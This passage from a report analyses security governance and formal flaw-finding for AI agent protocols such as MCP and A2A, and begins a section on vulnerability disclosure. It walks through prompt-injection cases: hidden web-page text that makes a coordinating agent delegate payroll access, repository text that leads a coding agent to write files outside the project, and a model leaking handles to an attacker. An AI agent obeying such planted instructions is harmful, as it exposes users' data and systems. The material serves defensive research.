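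The Core Maintainers then review the proposal. In a regular cycle, their review window opens six months before a release and lasts three and a half months. After a presentation, the sponsor opens a seven-day recorded vote. More than half of all Core Maintainers must vote in favour, and absences and abstentions do not count as support. Model Context Protocol currently lists eight voters, including the two Lead Maintainers, so a proposal needs five votes. Five votes against reject it, and any other result sends it back to draft. If the text changes materially during the vote, the maintainers must vote again. A Lead Maintainer can veto the outcome but is expected to explain why in public.

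The maintainers consider the proposal's prototype, its benefit to MCP's users, how much support it has, and how well it fits the project's roadmap and design principles. Security is not a separate criterion. After acceptance, the author adds the final specification text, and the sponsor checks that everything is complete, including the conformance tests.

| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
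|---|---|---|
| Idea | Working group | Argue on Discord or on a call, but not block |
| Draft | Sponsor | Comment on the pull request |
| Formal review | Core Maintainers | Comment on the pull request, but not vote |
| Accepted, not yet final | Sponsor | Report problems on the same pull request |
| Final | Core Maintainers, for any substantial revision | Open an issue against the specification, or write a competing SEP |

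Outsiders can comment at every stage. The author of a proposal has to record objections, but neither the author nor the maintainers have to answer each one.

### The conformance gate

In the Model Context Protocol, a proposal that changes observable behaviour cannot become final until someone has written a test for it. Observable behaviour is anything the other side of a connection can detect, such as a message, an HTTP status code or the way a local server exits. SEP-2484, which introduced this rule in 2026, explains that SDK developers had each been writing code from the specification's English text. Tests came later, if at all, and sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently.

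The test must pass against the proposal's reference implementation. It comes with a traceability file that has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal. MAY statements need no row. Each row points to a check or records why there isn't one. If the testing framework cannot yet express the check, the row should link to a tracking issue. If the other side could never observe the behaviour, a written reason is enough. Software that does not meet a SHOULD gets a warning instead of a failure.

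The July 2026 version of MCP requires a client to repeat the names of the method and the tool in the HTTP headers of each request to a remote server. The server must reject a request whose headers and body disagree. A check can test this by sending a request with `search` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. A server that runs either tool fails. The check catches errors made when a developer missed the rule, misread it, or broke the code in a later update.

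Conformance test results affect which tier MCP assigns to each official SDK. An SDK must pass every test for the first tier and 80% for the second. A developer who thinks a test contradicts the specification can open an issue and cite the text. If a maintainer marks the test as disputed, it stops counting towards the tiers until they resolve the dispute, and either side can ask the Core Maintainers to rule. The specification always prevails over the test. A dispute can also reveal an ambiguity in the specification before attackers find it.

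The gate couldn't test the researcher's consent rule, because a client that asked the user would send the same message as one that didn't. Her rule would get a row with a recorded exclusion, and because it is the proposal's only requirement, SEP-2484 would exempt the whole proposal from testing. Many of the rules that protect a user from a hostile server can't be tested through messages either, because they concern what the host displays or refuses to do.

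Even a complete set of tests cannot show that the requirements are sufficient, because the tests come from the requirements. If the specification lacks a necessary rule, the traceability file has no row for it and the test results don't reveal the omission. In the case of the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, a WPA2 conformance test would have passed the vulnerable devices and failed Windows and iOS, which were protected because they departed from the standard. Similarly, the two servers in the web page attack could each pass every test in MCP's suite.

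SEP-2484 requires no security tests beyond those that a proposal's own rules call for. Under it, the sponsor decides what counts as a requirement and whether the file is complete, while the maintainers of the test repository review only the code. The stated reason was that giving those maintainers the final say would let them veto changes when nobody had chosen them to approve changes. But the sponsor, who must object if a test author has excluded eight rules out of ten, belongs to or represents the group that wants the proposal to succeed.

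### How the July 2026 release removed sessions

For MCP's largest revision so far (2026-07-28), the maintainers froze a release candidate on 21 May and published the final text on 28 July. In the roughly ten weeks between, they asked developers of SDKs and clients to test the candidate against real workloads. Trial versions of the Python, TypeScript, Go and C# SDKs came out during that period, so people who relied on an SDK had less time to test.

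Some of the contents were new even to people who followed the project closely. According to the Model Context Protocol's index, the proposal to remove sessions dates from 11 March, ten weeks before the freeze, and the proposal to deprecate three older features dates from 14 April. A companion proposal to make the protocol stateless was older, dating from June 2025.

In the previous version, a remote server could start a session when a client first connected. The server returned a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request so the server could find its record of the conversation. An attacker who stole the identifier could try to send requests as that client. MCP's security guidance was already not to accept a session identifier as proof of identity, but a server that didn't follow it would treat the attacker as the real user.

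The new version has no session identifier. Each request states the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. An attacker can no longer hijack a session at the protocol level, but stealing an access token is still worthwhile because servers that require login still check one. Developers had asked for the change to make servers more reliable and easier to scale (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and security was not the main reason for it. Under the old design, an operator with many copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or share session records among all of them.

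The attack is no longer possible under the new text, but servers that still accept older versions of the protocol can keep issuing session identifiers, much as some TLS servers kept accepting SSL version 2.

The release also prohibits a server from asking the user for anything unless it is handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions only recommended this limit, so a hostile server could prompt the user at any time and hope for an answer. The maintainers also removed a command that listed a server's running tasks, because they saw no safe way to limit the list to one caller's tasks without sessions.

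### Akamai's criticism

While the candidate was open for testing, three researchers at Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, published an analysis of it called *The New MCP Specification*. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri agree that the release ends session hijacking at the protocol level and strengthens authentication, but they argue that it leaves server developers to build their own protections. Akamai sells security products for this kind of traffic, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though readers can check most of the argument against the specification.

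Their main concern is state that the client now holds. Suppose a tool is about to delete three files and needs the user's confirmation. The server replies with the question and a block of data called `requestState`, which records its progress. The client asks the user, then repeats the original call with the answer and the block attached. Any copy of the server can continue from there.

Model Context Protocol's example, published with the candidate, encodes the block in plain Base64, which anyone can decode. It contains step 1 and a list of the files a, b and c. The example was meant to show only the message format, but a server that trusted such a block would let a dishonest client rewrite the list. Someone with permission to delete three files could add a fourth that belonged to another customer.

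Web developers know how to prevent this. The server can add a code computed from the block and a secret key, and refuse any block whose code doesn't match. The block should also name the user and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse it for another user or after it expires. Zavodchik and colleagues acknowledge that the specification warns developers to verify the block, but object that it doesn't prescribe a method. Leaving the method open lets each developer choose a suitable one, but it also requires hundreds of developers to get it right separately.

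The same applies to handles, the identifiers that replace sessions when a server has to keep information between calls. A shopping server might issue a `basket_id`, which the model includes when it adds an item. If the server numbers its baskets in order and doesn't check who owns them, an attacker can reach someone else's basket by guessing its ID.

A handle also enters the model's context, which a session identifier did not need to do. The maintainers regard this as an advantage because the model can pass handles between tools. But hidden instructions in a web page could cause the model to send the handle to an attacker. If the server accepts anyone who holds the handle, the attacker then gets the same access that a stolen session identifier used to give. A server should therefore check the caller's access token every time and use the handle only to find the right record.

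Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about `_meta`, the part of each message that carries the client's description of itself. A client could add a claim that it is an administrator, and a poorly written server might accept it. This is a weaker criticism of the new version, because MCP messages could already carry `_meta` and any web server that accepts unsigned claims about a caller's privileges has the same problem.

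The new headers create a different kind of risk. They let a gateway, a machine that filters traffic in front of the server, see which tool a request is for without reading the body. An attacker could name an allowed tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body, hoping that the gateway checks only the header and the server runs the forbidden tool. To prevent this, the specification requires the server to reject requests whose header and body do not match. A server that fails to do so has an implementation bug, which a conformance test can find. Predictable handles would be much harder to detect with a test, because a server that issues basket 1041 after basket 1040 looks normal in any single exchange.

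The analysis raises a related problem of data exposure. Developers can now mark tool arguments for clients to copy into headers, and proxies often log headers. If a marked argument contains a patient's name, the name may end up in logs that many more people can read.

### Whether objections changed the text

The text did change after the first draft, but the published record rarely connects a change to an objection. *Key Changes*, Model Context Protocol's final list, includes an item that the May announcement lacked, the deprecation of Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register itself with a login service it has never used before. The list cites an ordinary pull request for this change and no SEP. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, and this one's number suggests it was opened around the end of May, about when the testing period began.

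The final list also renumbers three error codes introduced in the draft. The maintainers reserved a new range for MCP and left the old range to SDKs already using it, so a clash with existing software is a likely reason for the renumbering. The list does not record who requested either change. The May announcement was a summary, so some items missing from it may already have been in the candidate.

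The maintainers credited early testers with making the move to the new SDKs easier and thanked partners for validating the specification, which is evidence that feedback improved the tools. Akamai's main point was about protecting client-held state, and the final list contains no required method for doing so. Tracing a particular objection means searching the project's issues and pull requests, whereas the researchers who attacked a TLS 1.3 draft in 2015 could point to a public reply confirming that a change was needed.

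Testing also missed at least one mistake. When the maintainers reorganised the definitions of several message types, they accidentally removed the optional `_meta` field from five of them. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol restores the field. An automatic comparison of the old and new definitions would have listed the missing fields, but a person would still have had to notice that their removal was a mistake.

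### Deprecation and the new calendar

The July release also introduced a policy on removing features. A deprecated feature still works, but new software should not adopt it, and it cannot be removed for at least twelve months. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the policy, implementers wanted one because they could not tell whether "deprecated" and "soft-deprecated" meant different things or how long either would last, and some large companies complained about supporting old versions forever.

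Roots, Sampling and Logging entered this period in July. Roots let a client tell a server which folders to work in, and Sampling let a server request text from the client's model. The regular release planned for 28 September 2027 is the first that could drop the three features. The maintainers removed sessions without this period, in the release that introduced the policy.

The Core Maintainers may shorten the one-year period before a feature is removed if there is an active security risk. Model Context Protocol's policy defines this as a vulnerability that has no fix while the feature remains, and that either has a published advisory or is already known to be exploited by attackers. This test is strict enough that a weakness like the one in RC4, which had no practical attack for years, might not qualify until someone published an advisory about it.

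*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules future releases for each March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Two and a half months before a release, the maintainers stop accepting new features but continue to correct those already accepted. Trial SDKs come out a month later. A hard freeze begins two weeks after that, allowing only critical security fixes and fixes for release-blocking defects, each of which requires a full vote of the Core Maintainers.

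The two weeks between the release of the trial SDKs and the hard freeze matter most to outside testers. A researcher who needs running software to find a flaw has those two weeks to report it as an ordinary correction. After the freeze, she must persuade the maintainers that the flaw is critical or wait about six months for the next version. A longer gap would help her, but it would give SDK developers either less time to build the trial versions or a longer wait for each release. She can start earlier by reading the frozen text or running the prototypes that came with the individual proposals.

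### A2A's Technical Steering Committee

When Agent2Agent (A2A) moved to the Linux Foundation in 2025, its rules gave its Technical Steering Committee eight seats, one each for Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Contributors propose changes through GitHub issues and pull requests. The committee settles important questions about the specification, voting if discussion doesn't resolve them. A2A also has a test kit for checking implementations.

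Individuals hold the positions in MCP's governance and keep them if they change employer, although most work for companies that build on the protocol. MCP's procedure also has more formal stages than A2A's original one, but an outsider who proposes a change can find out in advance what evidence she needs and who will judge it. With A2A, she has less paperwork but depends more on whether the committee's members are interested.

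The difference matters for specification flaws, such as A2A letting an agent advertise skills it doesn't have. A repair might require independent proof of an agent's claims, which every company on the committee would have to support in its own products. Those companies know best whether the repair is practical, but they would also pay for it. MCP's maintainers face the same conflict of interest when they consider a costly rule for hosts.

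### Sponsorship and outside reviewers

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules in 2025, an author could submit a proposal without consulting any group, though a group's input was welcome. Now a working group or the Core Maintainers must back a proposal before its formal review begins.

There is a good case for this filter. Eight people vote on every SEP, and their time is scarce, according to the project's roadmap. Without a filter, important security proposals might wait behind weak ones. A working group can spot a duplicate, test whether an idea works with existing SDKs, and help a newcomer turn a complaint into a precise rule. It also gives each proposal someone responsible for finishing it.

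The extra work falls mostly on outside reviewers. An academic who finds a flaw may have a few weeks to work on it before her next project. She can report it in an issue, but changing the specification means attending calls, following a Discord channel, writing a prototype and persuading a group. To gain the right to block a bad decision in that group, she needs three months of sustained participation, a nomination from a member or lead, and seven days in which no lead or senior maintainer objects. Someone paid by a company to work on MCP can meet these conditions far more easily.

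The filter may also work against proposals that burden the people who might sponsor them. The consent rule would make work for host developers and might annoy their users, and host developers are among the people likely to sit in the relevant working group. They could decline to sponsor it for sound technical reasons or because it is inconvenient, and the result after 180 days would look the same. Nobody has to explain why a draft never found a sponsor, whereas a lead who closes a proposal for not fitting the roadmap must give written reasons, and the author can appeal to the Core Maintainers.

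Model Context Protocol's roadmap from November 2026 includes security among its five priorities. The security work it lists concerns identity, such as how an agent proves whom it is acting for and how to make a stolen access token useless. That work is valuable, but it would not stop the web page attack, because the host in that attack is genuine and every token is valid. The researcher would have to argue that her rule belongs under the security priority or accept the longer wait for review.

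### Who must approve security

No independent security reviewer has to approve a change to MCP. The author writes the security statement, the sponsor checks that the proposal is complete, and the Core Maintainers vote on it. The Core Maintainers may well ask the Security Interest Group for its opinion, but the guidelines don't require them to, and they can accept a proposal over the group's objections. At the IETF, by contrast, a single area director can hold up a document over a security problem.

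When the lead of an MCP working group refers a disagreement to the Core Maintainers, the maintainer who handles it should not share an employer with the people involved. The guidelines for SEPs contain no similar condition for whoever judges a proposal's security.

Mandatory approval by an expert panel could delay changes, because few people understand both protocol security and language models. The panel might also approve proposals too readily if it had to meet a deadline every six months. But comments that nobody has to answer are a weak safeguard, as the case of Dual EC DRBG showed.

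A middle option would be to require the sponsor to link a short review from the Security Interest Group, and the author's written reply, before the seven-day vote opens. The maintainers could still accept the proposal, but they would know of any objections, and researchers could later see what they had known. The group now meets once a month and would need enough volunteers to keep up with the queue of proposals.

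## Finding flaws by modelling the specification

Anyone can look for flaws in a published specification, even if its maintainers haven't appointed a reviewer. Careful reading catches bad sentences but often misses flaws that arise when several reasonable rules take effect in an unexpected order. To find those flaws, researchers turn the text into a model, a simplified description that a program can explore step by step. Cryptographers did this for TLS 1.3, and two research groups did it for agent protocols in 2026.

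### From sentences to states

An analyst first extracts the specification's requirements and records whom each one binds, how strict it is, when it applies and what it changes. She then defines states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of the facts the model tracks, such as whether a session is open, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to another. Finally, she writes an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state. A program called a model checker searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that makes the invariant false.

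Take an invented protocol with three rules: a server issues a credential when a session opens, either side may close the session, and a credential may expire. The model tracks two facts. The session is unopened, open or closed. The credential is absent, valid or revoked, and expiry counts as revocation. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, write a suitable invariant for a session *s*:

`session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"`

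In words, if a session is closed, its credential must be revoked. Two steps are enough to break it:

| Step | Session | Credential | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unopened | Absent | True |
| Open the session | Open | Valid | True |
| Close the session | Closed | Valid | False |

No attacker took part. The closing rule leaves out the credential, so the credential stays valid and anyone with a copy can keep using it. Two facts with three values each allow nine combinations. The rules can reach five of them, and only the state in the last row of the table breaks the invariant. If the analyst changes the closing rule to also revoke the credential, the search reaches four states and the invariant holds in all of them.

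A real server might close the session and revoke the credential a moment later. If the model treats these as two separate steps, the state between them would violate the invariant. The analyst has to decide whether that gap matters, or write a different invariant, such as that the server never accepts a credential from a closed session.

The number of reachable states grows quickly with the number of sessions. Three independent sessions of this kind have 125 reachable states, and ten have nearly ten million. Analysts therefore usually limit how many sessions, agents and messages a model contains.

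### AgentThread's survey of five protocols

In June 2026 Zheng and colleagues presented AgentThread, a system that applies this method to five protocols. Besides MCP and A2A, they studied the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which relies on verifiable identities; the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), now archived; and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

People collect the specifications, schemas and SDK documentation. Software then proposes a record for each requirement and rejects any record whose quoted source doesn't appear in the document. The model includes every reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. MCP's text produced 37 requirements, 11 transitions and 7 properties.

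AgentThread converts the records into TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps, and runs the language's model checker, TLC. As *COBALT-TLA* (2026) explains, TLC searches breadth-first, so it covers every state one step from the start before it looks two steps away. The first counterexample it finds is therefore as short as possible. The models distinguish the steps that a specification allows from ordinary events, such as an expiring token, and from an attacker's moves, so a reader can tell from a counterexample whether the failure needs an attacker.

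The researchers applied eleven checks to each protocol. These covered message format, sessions, identity, capability claims, credentials, delegation, hostile content, consent, logging, safe behaviour after errors, and composition with other protocols. That makes 55 cells:

| Protocol | Findings | Confirmed by tests | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
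| A2A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ANP | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ACP | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

By this count, tests on running software confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, and the other 23 concern only the specification. This split is uncertain because the paper's separate summary of test results lists seven more of the 35 as confirmed, in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol. TLC found only 24 violated invariants in the five single-protocol models, so some findings must have come from other sources, such as the combined models or gaps visible in the specification text.

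Of the 80 implementation tests, 64 covered SDKs, 9 covered combinations of protocols and 7 covered official MCP servers. Some replay a counterexample against the software and show that the bad state occurs. Others check the code for a missing function, which shows that the SDK offers no protection but not that an attack succeeds. In one case, MCP's session rules failed the model's check on safe behaviour after errors, but the SDK's HTTP layer compensated for the flaw.

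The most severe finding in a single protocol is that the Agent Client Protocol doesn't limit where a coding agent can write files and makes asking permission optional (a "MAY" in the specification). Hidden text in a code repository could therefore lead the agent to alter a file that is outside the project and that the computer later runs automatically. ANP has the strongest built-in identity checks and encryption of the five protocols, but it failed on consent, logging and revoking credentials.

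### Broken requirements, ignored advice and missing controls

The 35 findings require very different responses from the people who receive them. Zheng and colleagues label each one as a broken requirement (a MUST), ignored advice (a SHOULD) or a missing control. When a control is missing, the specification contains no rule, so the finding is in effect a proposal for one.

In MCP, TLC found the worked example above, in which a credential stayed valid after its session closed. MCP's text only recommended limiting how long tokens last, so this counts as ignored advice. The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so this exact sequence can't occur in it. In A2A, TLC found that an agent could pass on more authority than it had received. A2A sets no limits on delegation, so this counts as a missing control. All four confirmed A2A findings are missing controls.

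The researchers' main example of a broken requirement is harder to accept. They sent five hostile texts through the Model Context Protocol's SDK as tool results, and all five came out unchanged. They call this a direct violation because the specification requires tool outputs to be sanitised. But the rule begins "Servers MUST", so a server would comply if its developer sanitised the output before passing it to the SDK, even if the SDK did nothing. The SDK also has no information about what a particular tool's output should look like.

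The tests on official servers are better evidence, because the rule does apply to servers. A web-fetching server forwarded all five hostile pages, and a database server and a Git server each forwarded all three texts tried on them. Even so, the rule doesn't define "sanitize". A fetching server that deleted every sentence resembling an instruction would remove the steps from a recipe. The rule needs either a definition or a narrower duty that a server can carry out.

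The same question applies to larger counts of SDK defects. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports 1,270 cases in which one of ten official MCP SDKs does not implement a clause of the specification, and notes that many of these omissions may not affect security. Responsibility is clearer for message format. *MCPGuard* (2026), which looks for gaps in the Python and TypeScript SDKs, gives the example of an SDK that accepts a number outside the range the specification declares. The SDK reads every message before the application does, so it's the natural place to reject that number.

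### Failures between protocols

AgentThread also joins two models at a time through a bridge, the software that carries information from one protocol to the other. The bridge may be a host, a relay or a coordinating agent. Each combined model has its own security obligations. For example, text from one protocol must not increase anyone's authority in the other.

| Combination | Obligations | Failed | Example of a failure |
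|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | Tool output leads to greater authority for an agent |
| MCP and MCP, chained | 7 | 5 | Hostile text passes through an intermediate server |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | A request avoids a consent check |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | The two protocols define authority differently |
| A2A and A2A, federated | 4 | 2 | Delegated authority grows between organisations |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Hostile text leads to a local action |
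| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender delivers hostile text |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much |
| Total | 43 | 30 | |

Suppose a system combines MCP and A2A, and its coordinating agent reads a supplier's web page through an MCP server. The page contains a hidden instruction to give a booking agent access to the payroll system. The coordinator delegates that access through A2A, and the booking agent now has more authority than anyone intended. MCP did not stop the hostile text and A2A did not limit the delegation, but the escalation appears only when the two protocols are connected. Neither protocol requires a complete record of what the bridge between them did.

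The models broke 30 of the 43 obligations that the researchers wrote. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading this as the rate at which real deployments fail. Twelve of the obligations are positive controls, which check, for example, that a bridge doesn't invent a login or hide a delegation. If all twelve held, as controls should, then 30 of the other 31 failed. In the March forerunner to AgentThread, Zheng and Zhang found violations of 20 out of 21 composition invariants. Failure rates this high suggest that the obligations mostly describe protections that neither protocol contains. Confirming this is useful, though a reader of the specifications might have guessed much of it.

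Tests on running software confirmed the results for two of the eight combinations. They showed that hostile text can travel through chained MCP servers and from MCP into the Agent Client Protocol. The other six results come only from the models.

The researchers also asked who was supposed to provide each control. They recorded 32 gaps in four protocols. In 18 of those gaps, the specification assigns a duty but the SDK has no mechanism for it. No protocol assigns responsibility for the bridge.

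### A2ABreak's model of A2A

In September 2026 Lotfi and colleagues published a more detailed analysis of a single protocol, A2A version 1.0.0. Their system, A2ABreak, has a language model read the specification twice, once to extract data types and states and once to extract every sentence with a MUST, SHOULD or MAY. After merging the results and checking them against the text, they had 929 statements.

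Only 283 of these describe a change of state. Most of the others concern message fields, such as which are compulsory. The 283 statements initially produced 245 transitions, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions, which cover an interaction from the first look at an Agent Card to the end of the task. People check the work between stages. A complete run costs about $41 in language model fees, whereas an earlier study of mobile phone standards needed about 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

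A language model then searches this map for suspicious places, such as a sensitive transition with no authorisation check. A candidate counts as a flaw only if it works against fully compliant parties with every optional safeguard on, and violates a security goal stated in the specification. This rules out many easy findings, including any attack that depends on an operator leaving signing or authentication off.

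Eleven flaws met the conditions. Two concern discovery, one the start of a task, four its execution, and four the period when a task is waiting for input or credentials. The flaws include updates that keep reaching a client after it has lost access, agents that wait for each other forever, and paused tasks with no time limit. Lotfi and colleagues describe three in detail.

**Contexts without owners.** A2A lets a client group related tasks under a `contextId`, so that the remote agent can remember earlier messages. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. Suppose Alice's company is negotiating a contract with a remote agent in context X. Bob, who has an ordinary account with the same agent, starts a new task and gives X as its context. The server checks only that the task and the context are consistent, which is always true of a new task. The agent may then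 answer Bob using what Alice told it, and Bob's message becomes part of the history the agent uses for its next answer to Alice. Bob needs to know the identifier, which a careful operator would make hard to guess. The proposed fix makes each context's creator its owner and lets other clients use the context only with the owner's permission.

**Identity lost along a chain.** A user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C. Each agent can identify only the one that called it. C's request for credentials to an outside service travels back through B and A, so it seems to the user to come from A. The user has no way within the protocol to find out which agent needs the credentials. If B is malicious, it can keep a copy of whatever the user sends. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that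 work only for the intended agent.

Signing the Agent Card proves who published it, but an agent can still advertise skills it lacks. The proposed fix lets a third party vouch for a skill and requires clients to check that statement before handing over a sensitive task.

The researchers built separate formal models of these three flaws. In each model, A2A's existing rules allowed a counterexample, and the proposed repair removed it. The researchers haven't yet verified repairs for the other eight flaws.

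### False alarms and misses

Five searches by A2ABreak produced 17 different candidates. The automatic check rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the other 16 by hand, accepted 11, removed a duplicate and rejected 4 because existing rules already prevented the attack. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, which leaves out the duplicate:

precision = 11 / 15 = 73.3%

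About one report in four was a false alarm. Each took 15 minutes or less to check. The automatic check had caught only one of the five bad candidates, so without human review the paper would have reported four flaws that don't exist.

The other published score, F1, combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 73.3% and an F1 of 84.6% imply a recall of 100%. Nobody knows how many flaws A2A contains, so the researchers must have calculated recall using only the real flaws among A2ABreak's own candidates. The F1 score therefore does not account for flaws that none of the five searches proposed.

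PSMBench is a better guide to what the system misses. It covers 14 established protocols whose states and transitions people have worked out by hand. Lotfi and colleagues ran the first part of their system on it and recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even with a language model to match differently worded labels. *Drishti* (2026), a paper on auditing mobile network software, describes the same pattern in the benchmark's original results, where models found states much more reliably than transitions. A transition often depends on conditions stated many pages apart in the specification.

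If A2ABreak's map of A2A has similar gaps, it will miss some attacks. The map may also lack a rule that blocks an attack, which would produce a false alarm. No authoritative map of A2A exists to compare it with. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with other protocols, and uses small state machines for particular questions rather than one for the whole protocol.

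Lotfi and colleagues also gave the specification directly to Claude Opus 4.6, the language model that handled the hardest parts of their system. In two runs it proposed nine attacks. The same review rejected all nine, mostly because a rule elsewhere in the specification already prohibited a step in the attack. The researchers conclude that the model needs the explicit map to keep track of the rules.

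That is plausible, since a map should prevent the mistake of overlooking a distant rule. But the comparison gave the unaided model two attempts and A2ABreak five, and one of the review's tests was whether an attack fitted A2ABreak's map. A fairer trial would use equal numbers of attempts and reviewers who didn't know where each candidate came from. Stronger language models have also appeared since then.

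### A flaw or a design choice

A2A's maintainers had discussed contexts in public before A2ABreak appeared. On 25 March 2026, in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, amit-raut proposed changes to the Python SDK, including an optional check on who owns a context. One maintainer replied that the protocol doesn't require a context to belong to a single user, and that authorisation for contexts is up to the agent's developer. In April another added that the SDK never uses the context identifier to store or fetch data. It only passes the identifier and the caller's identity to the developer's code, which can use both to keep users apart. That maintainer also corrected several official samples that had handled contexts badly.

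The reply is reasonable as a description of the SDK, because some contexts are meant for several users and a library can't guess which. But the maintainers' own samples had got this wrong, which is good evidence that other developers will too. For tasks, however, the Java SDK now lets developers plug in authorisation for each user, according to WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026).

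Lotfi and colleagues anticipated the objection with a rule that vaguely leaving something to the implementer doesn't count as a deliberate design choice. The maintainers' replies were not vague, but they were in a GitHub discussion, not in the specification, where a developer would look.

There is also disagreement about what the specification already requires. Lotfi and colleagues read A2A's compulsory authorisation checks as covering only tasks. In *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent infrastructure, reads the same section as requiring a check on every operation, within the limits set for the caller. Sending a message into somebody else's context is an operation, so on that reading a server that lets Bob in may be breaking an existing rule, although the developer still decides what Bob's limits are. One sentence on who may use a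 context would settle the matter. A2A's steering committee has responded to the researchers and is working with them on the specification.

### Two verdicts on A2A's Agent Cards

AgentThread passes A2A on both identity and capability claims, but A2ABreak lists flaws in both. For AgentThread, Zheng and colleagues tested SDK version 0.3.25 and consulted the A2A project's published material in March 2026. For A2ABreak, Lotfi and colleagues analysed specification 1.0.0. The newer version is unlikely to explain A2ABreak's harsher verdict, because the Linux Foundation lists signed Agent Cards for verifying identity among that version's features.

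The two groups mostly asked different questions. AgentThread checks whether a claim is bound to the agent that makes it, so a rogue agent can pass by signing a false card with its own key. A2ABreak objects that the claim may be untrue. A2A can also authenticate each agent to the next one in a chain but still lose the identity of the user who started the chain.

AgentThread's pass is still generous. In March, Zheng and Zhang marked identity and trust as a gap in A2A and wrote that no protocol they studied cryptographically bound an agent to its list of capabilities. Signing was optional then and remains so in version 1.0. The Agentic AI Foundation warns in a guide for developers, "An unsigned agent card is a suggestion". Operators should follow A2ABreak's verdict over AgentThread's and treat the skills on a card as unproven, even if the signature is valid.

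### Small models and chosen properties

AgentThread's model of MCP has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and its model of A2A has four agents. No search goes beyond twelve operations. A counterexample within these limits shows that the model can violate the property being checked, but a pass means only that TLC found no violation within them. A2A's four passes are therefore weaker results than its six findings.

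One argument for small models is the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most design errors show up in small cases. The attacks known so far support it. The web page attack needs one host and two servers, and the identity flaw in A2A needs a user and three agents. But a flaw that appears only when hundreds of clients compete for the same task would not show up in a model with four agents.

The choice of properties matters more than the size of the model. All five protocols failed AgentThread's check on logging, which in the March version required at least one log record for every message. Any protocol that leaves logging to applications, as TLS does, will fail that check. The rule about closed sessions is also debatable, because people expect to close a chat and return to it without logging in again, which is possible only if some credential outlives the session. Such findings show that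 a protocol lacks a control the researchers wanted, but whether it should have that control is a separate question. The labels for broken requirements, ignored advice and missing controls at least show which findings depend on the answer.

A later study, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), deals with some of these problems. It examines four protocols that agents use to buy things for their users. The analysis was done in Tamarin, the tool from the TLS 1.3 analysis, which doesn't need a limit on the number of sessions. Most of the properties require that an event, such as the delivery of a service, happen only after a matching condition, such as payment for that same service.

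They chose each question before running the search. If a counterexample suggested a new question, they checked that question against the protocol's documents and tested it in a separate case, so that the same counterexample couldn't be both the reason for adding a property and the evidence against it. They also confirmed that the normal transaction could take place in the model, because a model in which nobody can pay would satisfy many security properties. For each violation, they added the smallest rule that would prevent it and ran the proof again.

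Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and 40 were new findings. The researchers validated ten representative findings with working attacks, checks of SDKs and schemas, or executable traces. To account for the language model without having to predict how it would respond to a web page, they assumed that the agent might make any request the protocol allows, whether because of hidden instructions or a simple mistake, and asked whether the payment rules would still hold. The same assumption would suit an analysis of MCP, for example to test a rule that requires consent before a local file leaves the machine.

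## How a vulnerability in an agent protocol is reported and disclosed

Most of the software industry uses coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and publishes it once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. For an agent protocol, this lets the maintainers prepare a fix in private, but users stay exposed in the meantime without knowing it. Publishing the flaw immediately would let developers start protecting their products sooner, but attackers would learn of it on the same day.

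### From private report to joint publication

ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard, sets out how a vendor should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between. A report that follows both goes through five steps:

1. The finder sends a private report to a contact the vendor has published.
2. The vendor acknowledges it, so the finder knows someone is dealing with it.
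3. The vendor triages the report, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is a security flaw, and estimating how serious it is and which versions have it.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, and keeps the finder informed.
5. The vendor releases the fix with a security advisory, usually under a CVE number, and the finder publishes her own account at the same time or soon after.

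These standards are voluntary for most vendors, though some governments now require reporting by law. The standards leave the publication date to the people involved.

The procedure becomes harder when several vendors share a flaw. In its guidelines for such cases, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, advises the parties to find out early who else has the flaw, agree on one release date, and bring in a neutral coordinator if there are too many vendors for the finder to handle. Telling more parties increases the risk of a leak, but a vendor who isn't told will have no patch ready when the flaw is made public.

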